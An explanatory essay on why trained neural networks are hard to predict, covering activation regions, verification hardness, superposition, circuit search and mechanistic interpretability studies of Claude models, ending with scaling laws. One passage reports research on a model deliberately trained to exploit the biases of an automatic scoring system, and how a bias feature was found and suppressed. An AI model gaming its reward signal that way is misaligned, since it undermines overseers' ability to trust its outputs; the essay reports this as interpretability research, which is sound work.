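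Someone who tried only zeros and ones would conclude that the networks were the same, although their outputs differ in the last two rows of the table, which use halves and twos. Passing the four tests doesn't limit what a network outputs for other inputs. If we take 100 times the output of the counting network and subtract 99 times the output of the difference network, we get a four-neuron network that still passes every test but outputs 100 when both inputs are 0.5. By choosing other multiples, we could make it output any number for those inputs.

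### Patterns of on and off

We can predict what networks this small will do from their weights, because we can work through every case. A neuron is *off* when it outputs zero and *on* otherwise, and as long as no neuron switches, the network follows one simple formula. In the counting network, the output is 0 when both neurons are off, *x* + *y* when only the first is on, and 2 − *x* − *y* when both are on. The second neuron is never on without the first, so these three formulas cover every case.

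A network of *n* neurons has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, each with its own formula. But most of these patterns are impossible if the network has few inputs. With two inputs, each pair of input values is a point on a plane, and each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line. Two lines cut the plane into at most four regions. A third line can cross each of the others once, so it passes through at most three regions and cuts each in two. That makes at most seven regions, one fewer than the eight on/off patterns of three neurons. By the same reasoning, 96 neurons in the first layer make at most 4,657 regions, whereas 2⁹⁶ is about 8 × 10²⁸.

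Further layers can produce many more. If *x* and *y* are equal and increase together from 0 to 1, the output of the counting network rises to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding that output into both inputs of a second copy produces two peaks, and adding a third copy produces four. Ten copies contain only 20 neurons but produce 512 peaks made of 1,024 straight pieces. Twenty neurons in a single layer could produce at most 21 pieces from one varying input. This doubling requires carefully chosen weights. If each copy's output were half as large, the second neuron in every copy after the first would never switch on, and there would be one peak however many copies we added.

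Such weights are rare. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied networks with random weights, *N* neurons and *d* inputs. They proved that the average number of patterns within a fixed part of the input space grows no faster than *N*ᵈ, however many layers the neurons form, and argued that the total over all inputs is about *N*ᵈ/*d*!, where *d*! means 1 × 2 × … × *d*. They then tried to increase the number by training a network of 96 neurons in three layers to memorise random labels for random points on a plane, a task in which extra regions help. The formula gives 4,608 regions for this network, and the count after training was never more than a small multiple of that.

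In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) later counted every region in small networks they had trained to tell three clusters of points apart. Their averages for networks with four inputs are close to those from Hanin and Rolnick's formula.

| Layers of 16 neurons | Regions counted | *N*⁴/24 | 2ᴺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,731 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 43,691 | 4.3 billion |
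| 3 | about 223,000 | 221,184 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4 | about 624,000 | 699,051 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

The number of inputs is the exponent in Hanin and Rolnick's formula, so the limit rises quickly as inputs are added, and it returns to 2ᴺ once a network has at least as many inputs as neurons. With five inputs, the largest network already had about 5 million regions. Gaines and Bi also trained a network of 128 neurons to predict Californian house prices from eight inputs, and stopped counting its regions after 8 million. The formula allows nearly 2 trillion for that network. Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks on the standard collection of handwritten digits, where each picture has 784 pixels, but they counted regions only along lines and flat slices through the space of possible pictures. Their result shows that training rarely produces the extreme complexity that many layers allow, but the list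 of formulas for a network that processes images can still be very long.

A network is simpler to describe close to any one input. Gaines and Bi proved that in a network with *d* inputs, a region borders on average at most 2*d* others (eight if there are four inputs), no matter how many neurons the network has. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) describe experiments in which the number of regions near the training examples dropped late in training, while the networks became harder to fool with small changes to an input. Such a drop makes a network easier to describe near those examples, but gives little information about inputs unlike them.

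### Proving that something never happens

An engineer who cannot list the regions may still hope to prove something about all of them at once, for example that a network controlling a boiler never sets the pressure above a certain limit. This is called *verification*. There is a simple reason to think no fast method works for every network.

Neurons can do logic when their inputs are 0 or 1. The neuron relu(*x* + *y* − 1) outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, the expression 1 − relu(1 − *x* − *y*) equals 1 if at least one input is 1, and relu(1 − *x*) swaps 0 and 1. An engineer can combine these pieces into a network that outputs 1 only if its inputs describe, say, a school timetable without clashes. Proving that this network never outputs 1 amounts to proving that no such timetable exists. A fast method for verifying every network would also solve every puzzle of this kind, so verification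 is NP-hard, like finding the lowest energy of a spin glass.

Even the much simpler question of whether a network has more than one region can be this hard. A network with only one region follows a single formula for every input, however its neurons switch on and off. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that a computer can answer the question quickly if the network has one layer of neurons between its inputs and its output, but that the question is NP-hard for networks with two or more such layers.

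Counting the regions exactly is hard even with one layer, because lines may be parallel or coincide, or several may meet at one point. The two lines of the counting network are parallel, so they make three regions instead of four. Stargalla and colleagues also proved, under standard assumptions, that with two or more layers no fast method can even estimate the number of regions to within an exponentially large factor.

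As with spin glasses, these proofs concern the worst cases, and a network produced by ordinary training may be much easier to verify. An engineer may also need a guarantee only for inputs close to a particular one. This requires checking only the nearby regions, though there can still be a great many of them.

### More features than neurons

Engineers would have less need to list the formulas if they knew what the numbers inside a network stood for. Researchers use the word *feature* for a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog's snout". If each neuron represented one feature, an engineer could tell from its activation whether the network had detected that feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons do represent a single feature, but many respond to several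 unrelated ones, and single-feature neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

One proposed explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. In the difference network from earlier, for example, the single number *x* − *y* carries two features, since relu(*x* − *y*) recovers *x* and relu(*y* − *x*) recovers *y* when at most one of them is on. When both are on, the number is 0, the same as when both are off. If the features are rarely on together, this rarely causes errors. The relu is essential. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that for two rare features stored in one number, a plain weighted sum always leaves at least half of the variation in each feature unexplained.

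Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. We can picture each feature as an arrow on a flat sheet, with the two numbers giving the position of its tip. When the features were on most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

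The pentagon shows why this works and how it fails. To read a feature, we measure how far the stored point lies in the direction of its arrow. If one feature is on at strength 1, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31, and the other two read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying relu leaves only the correct feature, at 0.69, which we can scale back up to 1. But if two features that are not neighbours are on together, their arrows partly cancel, so each reads only 0.19, while the feature between them, which is off, reads 0.62. Subtracting 0.31 and applying relu then leaves only the feature that is off. If each feature is on independently in 10 per cent of inputs, two or more are on together in about 8 per cent of inputs, but this falls to 0.1 per cent if each is on in 1 per cent.

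A layer of *n* neurons has only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A trained network could therefore hold far more features than it has neurons, and someone with a complete record of its activations would still have to find out which directions correspond to features. Shi and colleagues point out that the features of trained networks are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them.

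The features researchers can recover also depend on how they read the activations. A weighted sum can recover every combination of active features only if the layer's width grows nearly as fast as the square of the number of features active at once. A slower method, which searches for a small set of features that would produce the observed activations, needs a width roughly proportional to the number active at once.

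It is less certain how much of the untidiness in real networks comes from superposition. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition happens in small networks with artificial data, but wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones. A neuron can also respond to several features without superposition. Suppose one feature raises the activity of two neurons equally, and another raises the first neuron's activity and lowers the second's by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both features, but this isn't superposition, because there are only two features for two neurons and their directions are at right angles.

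### The rule that trains a network

Engineers also know exactly how the weights came about. They usually start with random weights and let a computer adjust them by *gradient descent*, a rule that takes only a few lines to write down and contains nothing about French or dogs. The computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error, works out how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this, often millions of times.

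Knowing the training rule does not tell us which network it will produce. Suppose we train on the four pairs of zeros and ones, and define the error as the squared difference between the output and the right answer. The counting network and the difference network both have zero error, so gradient descent would leave either one unchanged. The trained network's output for (0.5, 0.5) therefore depends on the random starting weights as well as on the rule and the examples. Someone who knew those weights and the order of the examples could find the output, but in general the only known way is to carry out the training. Lappalainen and colleagues had the same problem when different training runs of their fly model gave the T4c neurons opposite preferences.

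A learning rule can be much simpler than what it learns. A large network has billions of weights, and most of what distinguishes them from random numbers came from the training examples. Some AI researchers expect the same of the brain. They think scientists may work out how the cortex learns, and write a program that learns similarly, long before anyone can trace what a particular brain has learned. In experiments, researchers have trouble separating how the brain learns from what it has learned, because adults have already learned a great deal, while much of what infants do is inborn. If these AI researchers are right, such a program would be no easier to predict from its learning rule than today's networks are. Nobody has yet found such a rule for the brain, so the idea remains a conjecture.

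### The wrong level of description

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who campaign against building AI more capable than people, argue that weights are the wrong thing to look at. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they use the example of a car's differential, the set of gears that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds in a corner. Quantum physics covers every atom in the differential, but someone who asks how it works wants to hear about the gears. They argue that, in the same way, a person can know everything about the weights, the activations and gradient descent and still be baffled when an AI does something unexpected. These facts may fully determine the behaviour, but they describe it at too low a level.

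This is close to Anderson's point that a scientist can have all the basic laws and still be unable to work out what follows from them. It explains well why an engineer can have a complete file of weights and still not know what the network will do. But it does not show that a trained network has parts like the differential's gears. Somebody designed the differential from separate parts, each with one job. Gradient descent only reduces the error, and superposition suggests that it may spread a job over many neurons and give each neuron several jobs. A convenient higher-level description may exist for some networks but not others.

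Biology offers some hope, because a complicated mechanism can have a simple function. The crab's foregut circuit has many adjustable settings, but a programmer who only needs a steady rhythm can write one in a line of code. The behaviour we care about in a neural network may likewise be much shorter to describe than the neurons that produce it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also contrast modern networks with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in it meant, and they put the understanding of modern AI at less than a thousandth of that level, a figure they admit they did not calculate. The contrast is fair about what the numbers mean, but it is weaker as an argument about prediction. Deep Blue's engineers could not have predicted its moves without running it, or they could have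 beaten Kasparov themselves. They could make more general predictions, such as that the program would follow the rules of chess and that changing a number that valued a knight would make it give up knights more or less readily. Nobody can yet make such predictions from a chatbot's weights.

### Looking for the neurons responsible

If single weights are too low a level, researchers can look for a *circuit*, a group of neurons and the connections between them that produces some part of a network's behaviour. In the counting network, the first neuron alone gives the right output for the input (1, 0), but both neurons are needed to give the right output for all four combinations of zeros and ones.

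In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that it is NP-hard to find the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network, whether the circuit must match it on one chosen input or on every input. One of their proofs starts from a well-known NP-hard problem, finding a large group of mutual friends, and turns it into a neural network with one neuron for each person, one for each friendship and two more. For a group of four, the weights are set so that a circuit of 12 neurons is enough only if four people are all friends with each other. The circuit then consists of four neurons for the people, six for their friendships and the two extra ones. Finding the smallest circuit must therefore be at least as hard as finding the group.

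Even small circuits can be hard to find. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten neurons out of a thousand, and Adolfi and colleagues proved, under a standard conjecture, that limiting the search to small circuits does not in general keep the time needed manageable. Also, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of the smallest size. These limits on approximation do not alone rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

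Adolfi and colleagues were responding to neuroscientists and psychologists who hoped that artificial networks would make it easy to discover how minds work, since researchers can observe and alter every part. The proofs are a good argument against the general claim that full access makes such questions easy. Biologists studying the worm would still face a hard search for circuits even if they had every missing measurement.

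It is less clear what the proofs mean for networks that people actually train. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out, again under widely held conjectures, fast methods that fail on only a small number of possible networks. But trained networks are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so a method could work on every trained network and still fail on an enormous number of others. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that researchers look for extra knowledge about a network's structure, or restrict its design, to make the search feasible. Researchers also may not need the smallest circuit, because one with a few unnecessary neurons can still explain a behaviour. They have found useful circuits in some trained networks without a guarantee that these were the smallest.

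## How far have trained networks been explained from their parts?

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain what a trained network does more briefly than by listing its weights. Researchers look for features and the circuits that connect them, then change something inside the network to see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. They have explained a few small networks almost completely, but only parts of language models.

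### Addition on a circle

The best-known success concerns addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small *transformer* with about 227,000 weights to add the numbers 0 to 112 in this way, so that 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*). Transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, combine ordinary neurons with *attention*, which mixes information from different positions in the input.

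The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get nearly all the others right, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*.

By then the network was placing each number on a circle. Suppose the number *a* sits at *a*/113 of a full turn. Adding *b* means turning by a further *b*/113, and sums of 113 or more wrap around automatically. The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

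cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

A similar formula gives the sine. For each possible answer *c*, the network then computes the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*, which is 1 if *c* is right and less than 1 otherwise.

With a single circle, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so the two would be hard to tell apart. The network used five circles, on which moving from one number to the next takes 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn. A wrong answer that scores well on one circle usually scores badly on another. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

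Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by examining the weights and altering the network. Ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each circle, reproduced the weights that turn neuron activity into scores, with an error of less than 0.55 per cent. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula for one circle, and replacing them with their formulas raised the network's error by only 3 per cent. Removing any one of the five circles from the scores greatly increased the error, and removing everything except the five circles reduced the error by 70 per cent. These results are strong evidence that the network adds in this way, and the five circles describe it much more briefly than its 227,000 weights do.

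The researchers say they cannot yet predict when grokking will happen, even with this explanation. They traced the five circles back through training and found that the method had developed gradually between about the 1,400th and 9,400th passes, before performance on new pairs jumped. But they knew which circles to trace only because they had the finished network. The analysis also took a great deal of manual work for one simple task.

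An explanation of one network may not fit another that gives the same answers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that different training settings produced different circuits for this task. Simple networks without attention used every available frequency, which would mean 56 circles for the numbers 0 to 112, while transformers used far fewer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the circles that training produces to a kind of lottery among the random starting weights.

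### Proofs that use the mechanism

Deleting parts of a network tests an explanation only for the deletions someone tries. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove something about its answers to all inputs with less work than running the network on each one.

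Researchers trained 151 networks of the same design from different random starting weights. Each network received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The networks had about 8,300 weights each and used only attention, without ordinary neurons. On average, they answered correctly for 99.92 per cent of inputs.

The network gives each of the four numbers a share of its attention and copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their shares. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share relative to the others by about 3.4. If the largest number is 50 and the other three are 47, the 50 gets about 93 per cent of the attention, so the network outputs 50.

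Gross and colleagues then proved lower limits on the networks' accuracy. The most direct proof is to run a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the input would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes weighted averages. Suppose the network answers 50 for both the input 10, 10, 30, 50 and the input 20, 20, 30, 50. If the order of the numbers makes no difference, it must also answer 50 for 10, 20, 30, 50, which is in effect halfway between the two. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst possible order. It also calculates the network's attention and copying parts separately and reuses the results.

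The shortest useful proofs also rely on the rest of the explanation. The attention a number gets depends almost entirely on its size, so these proofs treat all numbers well below the largest as if they were as harmful as the worst of them, instead of checking each one separately.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
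| Use weighted averages and separate parts | 34 million | 95.31% | 16,000 |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The last column gives how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour completely, if the proof is right about its structure. Someone who only tries inputs has to record 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers.

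The table measures understanding by how much work it saves. Knowing how the parts fit together makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Going from the second proof to the third saves much less work and lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The networks were equally accurate in every case, so the lower guarantees reflect gaps in the explanation, not mistakes by the networks. The guarantees also tended to be higher for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern, even when the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends proofs of this kind as a general test of whether an explanation is both accurate and simple.

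Some of the short proofs guaranteed almost nothing, because their small approximation errors could add up. If a hundred errors each push the result up or down by 1 at random, they mostly cancel and typically leave a total of around 10, but a proof that doesn't account for their directions must allow for 100. In these networks, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. This would be a serious problem for networks with many layers, where more errors can build up. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about what typically happens instead of the worst case.

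### Codes and very small networks

Another approach is to ignore the exact values of most weights. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained small networks on logical formulas such as "inputs 3 and 6 are both on, or inputs 2 and 4 are both on". They recorded only whether each weight was positive, negative or zero.

One neuron can detect that two inputs are both on. In these networks, several neurons detect each pair of inputs, and the researchers call this group the pair's *code*. If inputs 3 and 6 both have positive weights to the same four neurons, an analyst can infer without running the network that it checks for that pair.

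Codes can share neurons, which lets a network detect more pairs than it could if each pair had a separate group of neurons. Suppose the codes for "3 and 6" and "2 and 4" share one neuron, and only inputs 2 and 3 are on. The shared neuron wrongly turns on, but the other neurons in both codes stay off, so later parts of the network can detect that neither pair is complete.

If no two codes may share more than one neuron, sixteen neurons can hold 20 codes of four neurons each but no more, because there are only 120 pairs of neurons and each code uses up six. Adler and colleagues found that their networks became inaccurate when the formulas grew too large for the codes to fit, and the networks seemed to have no other method. In this case the explanation shows why performance breaks down as well as how the network works.

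Researchers extracted the complete calculation from several networks, but nearly all their evidence comes from networks with a single layer of neurons between input and output. They have only preliminary results on separating the codes in deeper networks.

Some much smaller networks have still not been fully explained. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights and biases). The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, according to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo*, a summary of the release.

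The network that adds on a circle has more than 150 times as many weights as the largest of these, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Addition on a circle has a short mathematical description that researchers could recognise, and a small network may have no such description. ARC's standard also requires more than showing that a method accounts for most of a network's activity. *AlgZoo* states that, by this standard, the field is not close to fully understanding the paper's models.

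### Tracing one answer in a language model

Researchers who study language models usually try to partly explain one answer at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Single neurons are hard to interpret, partly because of superposition, so the researchers trained a substitute for them with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They labelled each feature by examining the texts that activated it.

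The substitute does not reproduce the model exactly, so for each prompt the researchers added corrections that make up the difference but that they cannot interpret. They also took the model's attention patterns as given instead of explaining them. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected later ones, discarded the weak links and grouped similar features by hand. The result is a diagram of the steps from the prompt to the next word.

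One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". A weaker link ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as the two steps.

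Because the diagram describes the substitute, the researchers tested the diagram's predictions on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step affects the answer, since a memorised sentence about Dallas would not lead to the capital of California.

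Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even then the diagrams captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They chose their published examples from these successes. In rhyming poems, for instance, they found that features for a rhyming word could become active before the model began the line ending in that word, but they saw this in only about half of the poems.

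Adler and colleagues object that such diagrams show which features affected which for one input, but not how the features depend on each other across all inputs or what function the network computes. This objection fits the Dallas diagram, but some features helped to explain behaviour across many prompts. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of an automatic scoring system. A feature for those biases was active in all 100 chat prompts they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the chat format. One bias favoured poems that end with a rhyme about the poem itself. Suppressing the bias feature and related features cut the probability of the model starting such a rhyme from about 48 to 12 per cent.

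### Words the model has not written

A later study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), looked for a kind of internal representation that works the same way across many prompts. A language model chooses its output from a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. For each item in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated which small change in the model's activations would make the model more likely to output that item, immediately or later. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to find the direction of change that generally has this effect. Comparing the model's activations with these directions gives a list of words that the model is, in a sense, ready to use.

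The list often includes intermediate steps that the model does not write down. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49, and 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the list in that order through successive layers. When the prompt asks how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, "spider" appears in the list. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

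The researchers tried such replacements on 50 two-step questions. The answer changed as expected in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A harder test used the same replacement for different questions. For example, replacing France with China should change the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the replacement was made at double strength. It usually failed when the original word had been only weakly present.

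Typically about 25 of these word directions are active at once, and together they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, but they have a large effect on some kinds of reasoning. In another set of two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of the unstated step into the part made of these directions and the rest. Replacing the first part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials, while replacing the rest did so in 28 per cent. When they replaced the rest but prevented the new content from influencing the word directions in later layers, the answer changed as expected in only 6 per cent.

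Much of what the model does does not depend on this list. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "Victor Hugo" instead of "Gabriel García Márquez" when asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Removing the most active directions across a wide band of layers brought the score on two-step questions close to zero, but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or judgements about whether a sentence was grammatical.

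The word list is useful because it is short, readable and partly predictive. But the current list does not determine the next one, which also depends on the other activations and on the weights. The list is therefore not yet a coarse-graining with its own rule, unlike pressure or the coarse cells of an automaton. It also leaves out concepts that need more than one vocabulary item, and it is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

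The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of how information becomes available for reasoning and speech in the human brain. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They questioned Anthropic's researchers during the study, and some later experiments were partly a response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

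### How far along is the field?

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed in a briefing to the US president that recent advances had solved the problem of AI's hidden reasoning. Neel Nanda, who now runs mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Yudkowsky and Soares, who recount the episode on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be to tackle the big problems in AI.

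Researchers are also modest about how much they have explained. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Lindsey and colleagues called the field "pre-paradigmatic" and said researchers were still looking for the right abstractions. ARC thinks researchers will probably need to find networks with a few hundred parameters easy to understand before they can fully understand models with billions.

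None of these researchers expresses the progress so far as a fraction, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate one. Gross and colleagues could measure how much work their explanation saved because they had a small network, a precise task and an exact answer to compare with. Nobody has a comparable measure for a language model. The range Yudkowsky and Soares give spans a factor of a hundred, and they offer it as a guess.

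Yudkowsky and Soares give better reasons for pessimism when they discuss a particular case. Some language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce found that neurons associated with dates and Bible verses were active when a model compared the two numbers. September 11th comes after September 9th, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. Suppressing those neurons corrected the answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but he and Soares point out that such a mistake would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program. They also argue that each generation of models is so much more complex than the last that interpretability research may never catch up.

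The evidence on that last point is mixed. Gurnee and colleagues' replacements worked more often in the two larger models than in the smallest, so at least one kind of internal step did not become harder to find as models grew. But larger models do more that needs explaining, and a replacement that works in 70 per cent of trials still leaves much unexplained.

How much progress is needed depends on what an explanation is for. ARC released its small networks during a debate between researchers with "ambitious" aims, who want complete explanations, and researchers with "pragmatic" aims. A developer who wants to know whether a model is exploiting a scoring system may learn enough from a few features. To guarantee that the model will never do so, the developer would need something like the proofs of Gross and colleagues, which so far cover only much smaller networks with one attention layer.

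## What can be forecast about a large network without looking inside?

A driver can check a tyre by measuring its pressure, without tracking the molecules inside. A developer about to spend a lot of money training a language model would like a similar number for the network. The best candidate is the *loss*, the average error that training reduces. A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Its error on one word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next, and the loss is the average of this error over many words. A loss of 3 means the model typically assigned the correct word a probability of about 5 per cent, and a loss of 2 means about 14 per cent.

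In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that the loss falls in a regular way as developers use larger networks, more text and more computation. They compared this regularity to the ideal gas law (quoted in Havlík, 2025, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*), which relates pressure, volume and temperature in much the same way for any gas. They hoped someone would find a theory that explained the regularity, as physicists had done for gases.

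### A law for the average error

Most developers now use a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022. For a network with *N* parameters trained on *D* words, it gives the loss as

*L* = *F* + *G*/*N*ᵃ + *H*/*D*ᵇ

No network's loss can fall below *F*, because the preceding text doesn't always determine the next word. The other two terms shrink as the network and its training text grow. Researchers find *F*, *G*, *H* and the exponents *a* and *b* by training networks of several sizes and fitting the formula to their losses. Training takes computation roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, because it runs the whole network on every word.

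Suppose the floor is 2, both exponents are 0.3, and the other two terms are each 0.8 for a network with 10 million parameters. Ten to the power of 0.3 is almost exactly 2, so a tenfold increase in size or text halves the corresponding term.

| Parameters | Text (relative) | Computation (relative) | Loss | Typical probability of the right word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 1 | 3.6 | 2.7% |
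| 100 million | 10 | 100 | 2.8 | 6.1% |
| 1 billion | 100 | 10,000 | 2.4 | 9.1% |
| 10 billion | 1,000 | 1 million | 2.2 | 11.1% |

Each row takes a hundred times as much computation as the row above, but the improvement is half as large. A developer who enlarged only the network could never get the loss below 2.8, because the small training text would still contribute 0.8.

A developer can therefore use the formula to divide a budget between size and text, but the two most influential studies reached conflicting conclusions about how to do so. Kaplan's group concluded that size should grow much faster than the amount of text, so developers trained early language models on too little text. Hoffmann's group concluded that both should grow at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers traced the disagreement to details that matter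 most for small networks, such as which parameters to count and how carefully to tune the training settings.

Lourie and colleagues then tested whether very small networks follow the law. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law, but with 256 combinations they found an accurate one. They fitted it to networks of 4 to 34 million parameters, and it correctly predicted the loss of networks with up to 268 million. Small networks need the wider search because good settings are rarer for them. About 8 per cent of the settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million.

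Predictions for much larger networks are less reliable. Fits to separate batches of 128 training runs agreed well near the measured sizes but gave very different floors. For illustration, a second formula with a floor of 1.5 and smaller exponents can be chosen to match the first two rows of the table exactly. Between those rows, it differs from the first formula by at most about 0.02. But for a network of 100 billion parameters trained on correspondingly more text, the second formula predicts a loss of 1.8 and the first predicts 2.1.

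### Why should there be a law at all?

Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible explanations, including superposition and regularities in the training data. No theory can yet reliably calculate the exponents from a description of the network and its data, so developers have to measure them. According to *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), the law depends only weakly on the network's design. This suggests that most details of the network have little effect on the law, as with the hopping particles of Machta and colleagues, although for the particles physicists can prove it.

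Theorists have had more success with another macrovariable, the *sharpness*, which measures how strongly the error curves in the direction of weight change where it curves most. Engineers choose a *learning rate*, which sets how far gradient descent moves the weights at each step. When a typical network trains on all its examples at once, the sharpness rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and then stays close to that value.

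A network with one weight shows where the 2 comes from. Let the error be ½*sw*², where *w* is the weight and *s* the sharpness. The slope of the error is *sw*, so one step with learning rate *r* changes the weight from *w* to (1 − *rs*)*w*. If *r* is 0.1 and *s* is 15, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5, and it soon shrinks towards zero. If *s* is 25, each step multiplies it by −1.5, and it swings further and further from zero. The boundary between shrinking and growing swings is at *s* = 20, which is 2/*r*. In a real network, the growing swings push the weights into regions where the error curves less, so the sharpness falls again. Theorists still lack a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks.

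Simon and colleagues see such results as the beginning of a general theory of training, which they call *learning mechanics*. Engineers can already use one result to adjust the learning rate so that a value tuned on a narrow network also works for a much wider one. The theory would predict averages over many weights and examples, and they leave the inner workings of particular networks to mechanistic interpretability. They also acknowledge that most macroscopic quantities obey no simple general law, or seem to obey none until they are plotted against the right quantity.

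The comparison with gases has limits too. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, match the loss to energy and the randomness of training to temperature. But this randomness depends on the weights and the data, and is stronger in some directions than in others, so training may not reach an equilibrium with a single temperature, as a gas can.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

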